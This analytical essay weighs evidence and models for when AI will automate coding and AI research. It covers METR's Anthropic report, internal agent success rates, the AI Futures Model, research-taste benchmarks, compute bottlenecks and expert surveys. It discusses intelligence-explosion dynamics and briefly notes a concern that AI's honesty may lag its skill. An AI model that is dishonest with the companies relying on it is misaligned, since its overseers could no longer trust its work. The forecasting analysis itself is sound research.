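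Most of the gap between 12x and 2x could come from work that AI does not speed up. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes half as long. If AI makes that same 55% only 6 times as fast, the overall speed-up is still 1.8x. The speed-up that employees report in polls could therefore double from 6x to 12x while the pace of research rose by less than a tenth, even if every employee answered accurately.

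Anthropic's third measure is its R&D Automation Index, which the company described in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic discloses that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model may misjudge who led a piece of work, and changing the rating model could change the estimate even if Claude's role stayed the same.

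Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The result depends heavily on the assumed curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. A logistic (S-shaped) curve through the same two points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% around the end of January 2027. Neither curve accounts for the fact that the last part of the work may be much harder to automate. Because "leading" work under supervision is less than doing it alone, even 100% on this index would not necessarily mean the company could manage without its researchers.

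### Success rates on real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published the success rates of AI agents on their staff's own tasks, grouped by task length, which is closer to the data that forecasters of superhuman coders want. In September, OpenAI released monthly figures for January to July, and in November it released a longer series using a revised method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon.

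From these charts, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure above the one the company reports to allow for errors in the agents' tools and for tasks that researchers had described ambiguously or that had no solution.

Naam compares these lengths with those predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon has doubled with each gain of about five index points. Extrapolating from this relationship gives a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real one, and about six hours for Google, 41 times the real one. He calculates that the growth curve published with *AI 2027* overestimates real task lengths more than a hundredfold.

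As dprkay reads METR's graph, Anthropic's score on the index is now rising by 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. By the same rule of thumb of five points per doubling, the 80% horizon would now double about every two months, compared with every four months before. If real tasks do not follow the index, those doublings are weak evidence of when AI could take over an engineer's job.

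Agents' success rates depend heavily on whether they include tasks where a person had to intervene. In OpenAI's September data, such tasks made up more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours, so including them more than doubles the success rate. OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. An agent can meet that description on some long tasks and still fail too often to be 80% reliable on half-hour tasks.

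The 80% standard leaves out some of what the agents can do. Naam's figure at that standard is 16 minutes, and in October the agents succeeded on 35% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these two figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The estimate is rough because the two figures may not include the same adjustments. It suggests that success on real work falls slowly as tasks get longer, so agents fail at some short tasks but complete many long ones.

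The forecasters had expected a gap between benchmarks and real work. METR had warned that its contractors took up to about ten times as long as experts would, and Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* expected a gap too. If the companies measured task length by the time their own experts would need, a tenfold correction would shrink Naam's gaps from 33x and 41x to about 3x and 4x.

Lifland's April 2025 forecast already included a 20-fold correction for this gap. Replacing his 20 with Naam's 33 or 41 adds 0.7 to 1 doubling, or three to five months at his doubling time of 4.5 months. A correction matters far more for Jurkovic, whose threshold was only 1.5 working months on METR's scale. If he had meant 1.5 months of real work, multiplying by 33 would add five doublings, or almost two years.

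Naam's claim that the gap is growing is more damaging to early dates. In September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He uses the November data to argue that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* curve predicts. If this slower growth continued, a fixed correction such as Lifland's would become too small, and the delay would lengthen every year.

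Four months is a short period for such a conclusion. With a doubling time of four months, METR's trend implies just one doubling between June and October, which a change in the mix of tasks could hide. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder work, even when the tasks would take a person equally long, so the measured success rate could stay level while the agents became more useful. OpenAI's figures would be better evidence on the trend if the company tested each new model on the same past tasks.

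### Faster research with unreliable agents

METR's finding and Naam's can both be true, because an agent can save a researcher time without being reliable. Suppose a researcher has several six-hour tasks and lets an agent try each one first. The agent succeeds 35% of the time, checking its work takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. The average task then takes 0.5 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.4 hours, so the researcher works 1.36 times as fast. If the success rate rose to 60%, the average task would take 2.9 hours and the researcher would work 2.1 times as fast. In both cases the company still needs the researcher, and the agent falls well short of 80% success on six-hour tasks.

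This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI assisting people instead of working alone. It also means that METR's result is about how fast AI progress is moving now, while the internal success rates are about how much remains before AI can do all the coding. A forecaster could accept both and conclude that more work remains than benchmarks suggest, but that companies are getting through it about twice as fast.

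Anthropic's index and Naam's figures could also conflict. The index may have risen faster because Anthropic got better at training models on tasks that a computer can grade, with little effect on ordinary research. In that case the doubling would not bring a superhuman coder much closer. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may do better on real tasks than OpenAI's and Google's, which would make Naam's figures a poor guide to the leading company. Naam says he used little data from Anthropic because it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

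The most useful missing measurement is therefore how often each new Anthropic model succeeds on a random sample of the company's past research tasks, as scored by people who don't know which model did the work. The results should separate tasks the agent finished alone from those in which a person stepped in. If the rate of success without help has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, the acceleration extends to real work. If that rate has barely changed while AECI climbed, Naam's criticism applies to Anthropic too.

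That test would not show whether AI caused the acceleration. To find out, the company would need to track how much computing power its newest methods require to reach a fixed level of performance, and compare teams that have the latest internal model with teams that get it a few months later. Anthropic gave METR its records on algorithmic efficiency, but METR could not publish its estimates from them. Delaying a model for randomly chosen teams would set back a company that is racing its competitors, and METR's trials suggest that many researchers would object to working without it.

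## Models in which AI speeds up its own development

If AI already speeds up AI research, a forecaster who extends past trends at their old rate will probably get dates that are too late. The alternative is to simulate the feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. The AI Futures Project built such a model in December 2025 and has revised it since. In August 2026, the project's members used the model to forecast when the automated coder (AC) would arrive, and their median dates fell between November 2027 and January 2030. Three months later, they concluded that the model had badly underestimated how much AI was speeding up research.

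### How the AI Futures Model works

The model measures AI capability on a single scale, effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Using twice as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient raises effective compute sixfold. Since August the AI Futures Project has usually converted this scale into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. The starting values in August were 161 points and growth of 15 points a year.

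The simulation moves forward in small steps, and each step goes around the same loop:

1. The forecasters supply projections of how much computing power and how many human researchers the leading company will have.
2. The current level of effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The model combines the work of people and AI into one quantity of coding labour.
3. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. Extra coding labour only partly makes up for a shortage of computing power.
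4. The model multiplies the experiments by research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting them. A company with twice the taste learns as much from half as many experiments. AI's own taste improves as effective compute grows.
5. The resulting research makes software more efficient, although each improvement takes more research than the last. More efficient software and more training compute raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

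An example with invented numbers shows how a large speed-up in coding can produce a much smaller speed-up in AI progress. Suppose AI doubles a company's coding labour but computing power for experiments stays the same, so the company runs 1.4 times as many experiments. Software that would have become 3 times as efficient in a year now becomes 4.7 times as efficient. If training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute rises about 19-fold instead of 12-fold. Capability grows with the logarithm of effective compute, so progress is only about 18% faster.

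AC corresponds to some level of effective compute, and the forecast date is when the simulation reaches that level. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling slightly above 100%. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important coding tasks, which the AI Futures Project considers unrealistic. That view is reasonable, but it means the model assumes AI will eventually master every coding task and estimates only when.

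The December 2025 model put full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than the group's April 2025 work did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay to smaller speed-ups in research before coding is fully automated. In the April version, forecasters chose a speed-up for the superhuman coder, such as Lifland's 8.5x, and assumed the pace of research would rise towards it. The newer model instead calculates the speed-up from the feedback loop in which AI accelerates its own development, where scarce computing power and diminishing returns reduce it.

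一色 (2026), a Japanese technology columnist, gave the model's headline dates in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* as May 2031 for AC and July 2034 for artificial superintelligence, and attributed the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. Slower growth in computing power would delay AC in this model, but the group itself emphasised the smaller speed-ups.

The dispute about superexponential growth also remained. In December the model still predicted when AC would arrive from the time horizon AC required, and one user of the model's website found that the predicted date moved to 2042 if every doubling of the horizon took the same increase in effective compute.

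### Three ways to date the automated coder

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute AC requires, one based on coding uplift and the other on company revenue. It was dissatisfied with the time horizon because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. Each of the three forecasters weighted the methods and combined the results, and all three gave uplift the most weight.

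The uplift method has a simple version that needs only three numbers. It assumes that the extra speed AI provides, which is the uplift minus one, grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift at AC and D is the doubling time in months, then AC arrives after

D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x at AC. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. The other rows below change one input at a time.

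| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.6 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | spring 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 100x | May 2029 |

Raising the assumed uplift at AC from 20x to 100x delays AC by a year, as does lowering the starting uplift from 2x to 1.2x. But forecasters have a better idea of the uplift at AC than of the required time horizon, for which Lifland's April 2025 interval spanned centuries. The full model gives an uplift at AC of 32x in the median case. Kokotajlo used a lower figure because the model doesn't account for people having AI do coding tasks in less efficient ways than a human would.

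The doubling time is the weakest of the three inputs. It comes mainly from surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up. The estimates rose from 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4x for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later, so the extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

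The two surveys are hard to compare. The 1.25x is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x is a geometric mean from another survey. Lifland and colleagues argue that employees probably exaggerate but that this affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration has grown. That is true if people overstate the extra speed by a constant factor. But if they overstate their total speed by a constant factor, the doubling time changes a lot, because 1.25x is so close to no uplift. For example, if both answers are divided by 1.2, the extra speed grows 56-fold instead of twelvefold. The extrapolation would then start from a lower uplift but grow much faster.

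A reader of the August update raised a different objection, that programmers can become far faster with AI even while AI alone still produces nothing. A 20x uplift means AI is doing about 95% of the work, but if the other 5% is indispensable, a company still needs the people who do it. The full model addresses this objection by assuming that AI eventually masters every coding task. Someone who doubts that assumption can accept the whole uplift trend and still expect AC much later.

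The revenue method fits a curve relating ECI to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown tenfold with every 15 ECI points. The forecasters extend the curve and guess how much a company would earn when it first achieved AC. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected this to slow and used 5x to 7x as the current rate. At 6x a year, a tenfold error in the required revenue moves the date by about 15 months. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, so it could rise quickly without AI getting much closer to replacing engineers.

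Kokotajlo's August forecast, which draws on all three methods, had a median of November 2027 for AC, six months earlier than the simple uplift calculation gives. The full model includes AI's speed-up of research. Uplift also grows faster near the end, because it doubles when AI goes from doing 90% of the work to 95%. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, had a median of January 2029. Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070.

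### How independent the methods are

Kokotajlo guessed his inputs for all three methods without working out what dates they would produce. The methods gave nearly the same date. He wrote that they had done so "independently", and the agreement made him somewhat more confident.

The three methods draw on different evidence, so an error in the human times for METR's tasks would not affect Anthropic's revenue curve. But all three use the same simulation, with the same projections of computing power and the same feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If growth in computing power slowed in 2027, all three dates would move later. The same person also chose the required horizon, the required revenue and the doubling time of uplift, each with considerable freedom. Agreement between the three dates may show only that his guesses fit his general sense of when AC will arrive.

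The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. But Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs, so his agreement is weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo's fourth check compares real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario, which has about 1.75 years between its starting point and AC. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that period takes 2.33 years and AC arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, AC arrives in early 2028. This check also overlaps with the others, because the comparison includes AI's uplift to research.

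### The update of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the update of 10 November. METR estimated the pace at 1.9 times its historical level, an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical level.

Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic half of progress, as the group assumed in April 2025, that half must run 2.4 times as fast to produce the 1.7x overall. Employees must speed up by more than that, because they also need computing power for their experiments.

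Even in Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x or more by November had less than a 4% chance. The three dating methods had agreed, but they shared a simulation that was wrong about the near future. The speed-up also came about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

To see what the surprise implied, the group kept only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution reached a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was February 2027. In the median case, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The dates moved later when the group also required a 1.2x speed-up in May, because this implied slower growth than in most of the futures that met only the November condition. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months means the extra speed above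 1x doubled about every three months.

The update also includes several simpler calculations:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Simulated runs that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per ECI point, with no meaningful automation a year ago | July 2027 |
| The same, using employees' reports for the past year | December 2027 |
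| Trend in Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Employees' reports of labour uplift, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

The simple methods leave out any further acceleration as AI improves, which is a reason to expect earlier dates than they give. But two of them rely on employees' reports, which may be too optimistic.

All the authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The update focuses on SAR, but a SAR must already be an AC, so anyone who expects a SAR in 2027 must also expect an AC by then. Lifland's median for AC is therefore at least two years earlier than the January 2030 he gave in August.

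The group considered whether the model failed because of wrong inputs or wrong structure, but reached no strong conclusion. One of its leading hypotheses is that the model is wrong about coding by systems just short of AC, and the August numbers make this plausible. Kokotajlo gave AC a 10% chance by January 2027, more than twice the chance his model gave to a 1.7x speed-up two months earlier. This suggests that in many runs the large speed-ups came only with AC or shortly before it. If AI that still needs people can speed up research this much, today's 1.7x is weaker evidence that AC is close than the filtered runs imply.

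More generally, filtering treats 1.7x as known, although METR gave a wide range for the overall acceleration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that the true figure is 1.7x or more, and thinks METR's result was four times as likely in that case as otherwise. The result then raises the chance to only 14%. A forecaster who started at 20% would end at 50%. Accepting 1.7x also means distrusting the August model, which leaves less reason to trust the few runs of that model that happened to match. The simpler calculations are safer on this point, and they still mostly give dates in the second half of 2027.

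thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also thinks that people who changed their minds sharply in November should have done so months earlier, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration.

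### Measuring research taste

Research taste matters more for SAR than for AC, but it affects both dates because better taste speeds up the research that leads to AC. In August, Lifland assumed that a top researcher gets about 4 times as much out of the same experiments as a median one. He had raised that figure from 3.7, and had also assumed that AI's taste would improve faster, because of preliminary results from the evaluation group P-Zero Research.

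*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight open-ended research problems, measures part of this skill directly. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries out the experiments. This keeps a model from scoring well just because it writes better code. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, or after 120 hours in total.

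Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared each model with the best human attempt by how much experimental computing power each needed to reach a given score. A model that matches the expert's score with half the computing power has a multiplier of 2x. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3x (95% interval 1.15x to 4.37x). A run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

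The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without speeding up. Both can be true because, when scores flatten out, a small improvement in score corresponds to a large reduction in the computing needed. Suppose an expert scores 80 after 20 hours of computing and 84 after 40. A model that scores 84 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 2x, although its score is only 5% better than the expert's after 20 hours.

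Forecasting models use the multiplier because it measures how much more a company learns from its experiments. But it is the less stable of the two measures, and its faster trend covers less than a year. Extending the 3-month doubling for a year gives a 16-fold improvement in taste, while the 14.6-month trend in scores gives less than a twofold improvement.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. The similarly named benchmark *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The proposals came from an AI model and concerned only safety research, so the result may not apply to research that makes AI more capable. Together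 the two benchmarks suggest that AI can already run a well-defined investigation as well as an expert but is much worse at deciding what to investigate, and a SAR needs to do both.

### Whether the loop runs into a bottleneck

The best-known objection to fast feedback is that researchers need computing power for experiments, and AI coders can't supply it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calls this the best objection to such an explosion, but argues that labour can replace computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other industries suggest.

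A standard economic formula shows what is at stake. If L is the increase in research labour and computing power stays the same, research speeds up by

(0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how well labour can replace computing power, and the more negative it is, the worse the bottleneck. The equal weights of 0.5 are an assumption. The table shows how much labour would have to grow to reach the 2.4x speed-up in algorithmic research calculated above, and the maximum speed-up possible with unlimited labour.

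| ρ | Labour needed for 2.4x | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | impossible | 1.3x |
| −1 | impossible | 2x |
| −0.4 | 9.3x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 6.9x | 32x |

If METR is right about Anthropic, the first two rows are wrong. The evidence can't distinguish between the last two, although research would level off at less than six times its normal speed in one and could accelerate far beyond that in the other. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, likewise writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the speed-up so far rules out the strong bottlenecks some economists have defended, but not ones that take effect later.

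Estimates of how much researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress differ widely. Kwa guessed in July that research would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Anthropic had claimed that doubling the speed would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes to mean about 40x. The post argues that a 40x uplift would far more than double the speed of progress. If Anthropic is right, employees could report very large speed-ups while the company advanced only modestly faster. If Kwa is right, the 12x speed-up that employees reported in October should have produced more progress than METR found, so the reports must be too high.

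Davidson divides the loop into three links. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the link from better AI to research labour is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind only slightly about whether labour alone can keep increasing the total effort, partly because some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs, which need more computing power. Some of the recent acceleration came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, so people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should think the link from effort to better AI is stronger than they used to.

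He concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but is less sure that progress will keep accelerating once it arrives. The date of AC depends mainly on the first conclusion. A bottleneck that appears once research is running at five times its normal speed could prevent an intelligence explosion without delaying AC much.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues found that AI's feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. A loop can speed up progress without sustaining itself. Suppose AI improves by 10 units, which leads to research that adds another 6, then another 3.6, and so on. The total levels off near 25 units, and further progress needs new computing power or new people. If each round added more than the one before, the loop would keep accelerating without them. A pace of 1.7x is compatible with either case, so METR's report does not refute the September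 finding.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Suppose the pace is now 2x and doubles with each year's worth of progress at the old pace. Successive years' worth of progress then take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them fits into one calendar year. If each doubling takes two years' worth of progress instead, the limit is two calendar years. If the pace stays at 2x, ten years' worth of progress takes five years.

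Data could also hold back progress. The AI Futures Model has no separate limit on training data, which amounts to assuming that data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland thinks that adding a limit would make the forecast date for AC slightly later, especially if AI-generated data proves unreliable. Halstead suggested that companies may also be unable to rely on AI's judgment or honesty even when it has the technical skill. If those qualities improve more slowly than skill does, the growth of uplift would slow as AC approaches. He used intuition to allow for this and other omissions, reducing the model's chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

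### Dependence on one company's evidence

Most of the November forecasts rely on evidence from Anthropic. The 1.7x figure comes from METR's report, and most of the rest comes from employees and internal records. Outsiders can check little of this evidence because of Anthropic's redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found METR's report "missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project or see the unredacted version, agrees that the debate most urgently needs far more and better evidence.

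The redactions directly affect the calculation of AI's contribution. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, notes that the public version lacks METR's evidence for ruling out training compute as the cause of the acceleration. If AI caused only 40% of the acceleration, instead of the 80% that METR guessed, its contribution would be about 1.4x instead of 1.7x. If AI caused 80% but the overall acceleration was 1.4x, which is METR's estimate for all developers, its contribution would be about 1.3x.

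Anthropic has made similar statements elsewhere. Six weeks before METR's report, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. In the filing for its share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks it has already met it. These statements make it less likely that METR misread the data, but they come from the same company and probably draw on the same internal measurements.

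The AI Futures Model uses ECI to measure capability, but Naam finds that success on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google is far lower than ECI scores suggest. If he is right that the gap is widening, each additional ECI point adds less to research than the last, and AI speeds up its own development less than the model assumes. The November update estimates that at Anthropic, by contrast, each point has recently added more.

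## Surveys, forecasting platforms and individual judgments

A handful of people produced the forecasts described so far. Surveys and forecasting platforms collect the views of hundreds or thousands, and their central dates for human-level AI mostly fall between 2028 and 2050. Few of these groups were asked about coding. Most predicted when AI would reach a harder milestone, and some answered long before the coding agents of 2026, so the later dates don't necessarily contradict forecasts of a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2030.

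### The questions and the answers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than people. The group collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The year by which they gave it a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

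AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation. The answer was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 this time, which is still 56 years after the date for HLMI. AI Impacts thinks definitions and wording explain part of this gap but is not sure why it is so large. The gap is eleven times as long as the one between the April 2025 forecasters' medians for the superhuman coder.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The superforecasters qualified by forecasting accurately in tournaments, mainly on geopolitics (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical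 occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

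Both years leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. With that chance included, the experts' forecast reaches even odds only when the conditional probability is 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That probability is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057. The calculation is rough because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers.

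Anyone can forecast on the website Metaculus, which combines the answers into a community date. In August 2025, the median forecast for its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027, with a 25% chance of a date after June 2030. By late July 2026, the median had moved to 23 August 2028. The median wait grew from about 20 months to 25 during a year in which AI's coding ability rose quickly.

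Metaculus also has a harder question about the first general AI system, which must have robotic skills as well as intellectual ones. In March 2026 the community date was September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and in late July it was October 2032. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition as too strict in one way and too lenient in another. Robotics lags behind, so an AI could do remote jobs or scientific research years before it qualified. But the definition does not require long projects or new scientific insights, so an AI could also qualify without being able to do most remote jobs.

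The most recent poll, by the news site Cybernews, was small and informal. It surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. 22% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected it around the end of the decade, although 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

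| Group | When asked | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Every task, better and cheaper than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, same survey | December 2024 | Every occupation automatable | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if the panel agrees it exists before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
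| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system, with robotics | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, 103 researchers | October 2026 | AGI at the level of a well-trained person | 2029–2031 |

All of these answers predate METR's November report on Anthropic. None of the milestones is a superhuman coder.

### The few questions about programming

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel more directly about coding, but in terms of benchmark scores rather than engineers' work. In late 2025 it asked what the best AI score would be on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes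 that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, so the surprise depended on very few problems.

The spring 2026 survey included two questions about METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

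The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. Experts gave a median of 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. The experts' answer is hard to reconcile with their forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling every seven months, while growing from 3.4 to eight hours by mid-2030 means taking almost three years to double. Growth would have to become about five times slower from one year to the next. Some experts may expect that, but many probably answered the two questions separately. Respondents to the panel's first three surveys spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

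Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings. At one doubling every four to seven months, the trend would reach eight hours between September 2026 and early 2027, at least three years before the experts' date.

The panel has also judged a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* describes this scenario as one in which AI surpasses software engineers and also develops new cures for cancer on its own. Someone who expects superhuman coders in 2029 and cancer cures in 2040 would have to call the scenario unlikely. One expert objected that bottlenecks in areas AI had not yet mastered would slow its impact. That is a good reason to doubt the cures, but a weaker reason to doubt the coding.

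Interviews give a better idea of what researchers think about coding itself, but they don't provide dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected AI to get better at coding, then mathematics and eventually AI development, and to gradually change from an assistant into an autonomous developer. They disagreed about what would follow, with academics more doubtful of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

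### How much of the gap comes from the question

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 for AGI. In August 2026, Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030. Differences in what the two dates refer to, and in the evidence behind them, explain part of that 20-year gap:

- **The milestone is harder.** At the turn of 2026, Lifland expected 2.5 years between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. That assumes AI speeds up research along the way. If it triples the pace on average, covering the same distance without the speed-up takes 7.5 years.
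- **The system must be on sale, affordable and recognised.** A company could have it internally for months before selling it, and half of the panel would then have to agree that it qualifies. One to two years is a plausible allowance.
- **The evidence is older.** The 80% horizon doubled between the baseline that the experts saw and Claude Mythos Preview. Their eight-hour date implies about 21 months per doubling, so the new result is worth almost two years on their own assumptions.

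Together these account for roughly five to eleven of the 20 years. The other nine to fifteen reflect real disagreement. Counting the chance that AGI does not arrive this century would add about seven more years.

As a rough test, the next table gives every group the same coding milestone and varies only the pace. It extrapolates from each group's eight-hour date, at the pace that group implies, to the two time horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required for a superhuman coder in April 2025. The last row starts from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. All the entries are calculated; the panel never gave these dates.

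| Pace | 1.5 working months (240 hours) | 10 working years (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 21 months per doubling | early 2039 | early 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 11 months per doubling | late 2032 | late 2038 |
| Recent trend, 4 months per doubling | spring 2028 | mid-2030 |

Even for the same milestone, the experts' expected pace gives dates 11 to 20 years later than the recent trend does. Much of the remaining disagreement therefore seems to be about how quickly AI's coding ability will grow. The experts' position on this is weak, because AI progress nearly overtook their near-term forecast while they were still answering. Their doubts about what happens after coding is automated have not been tested in this way.

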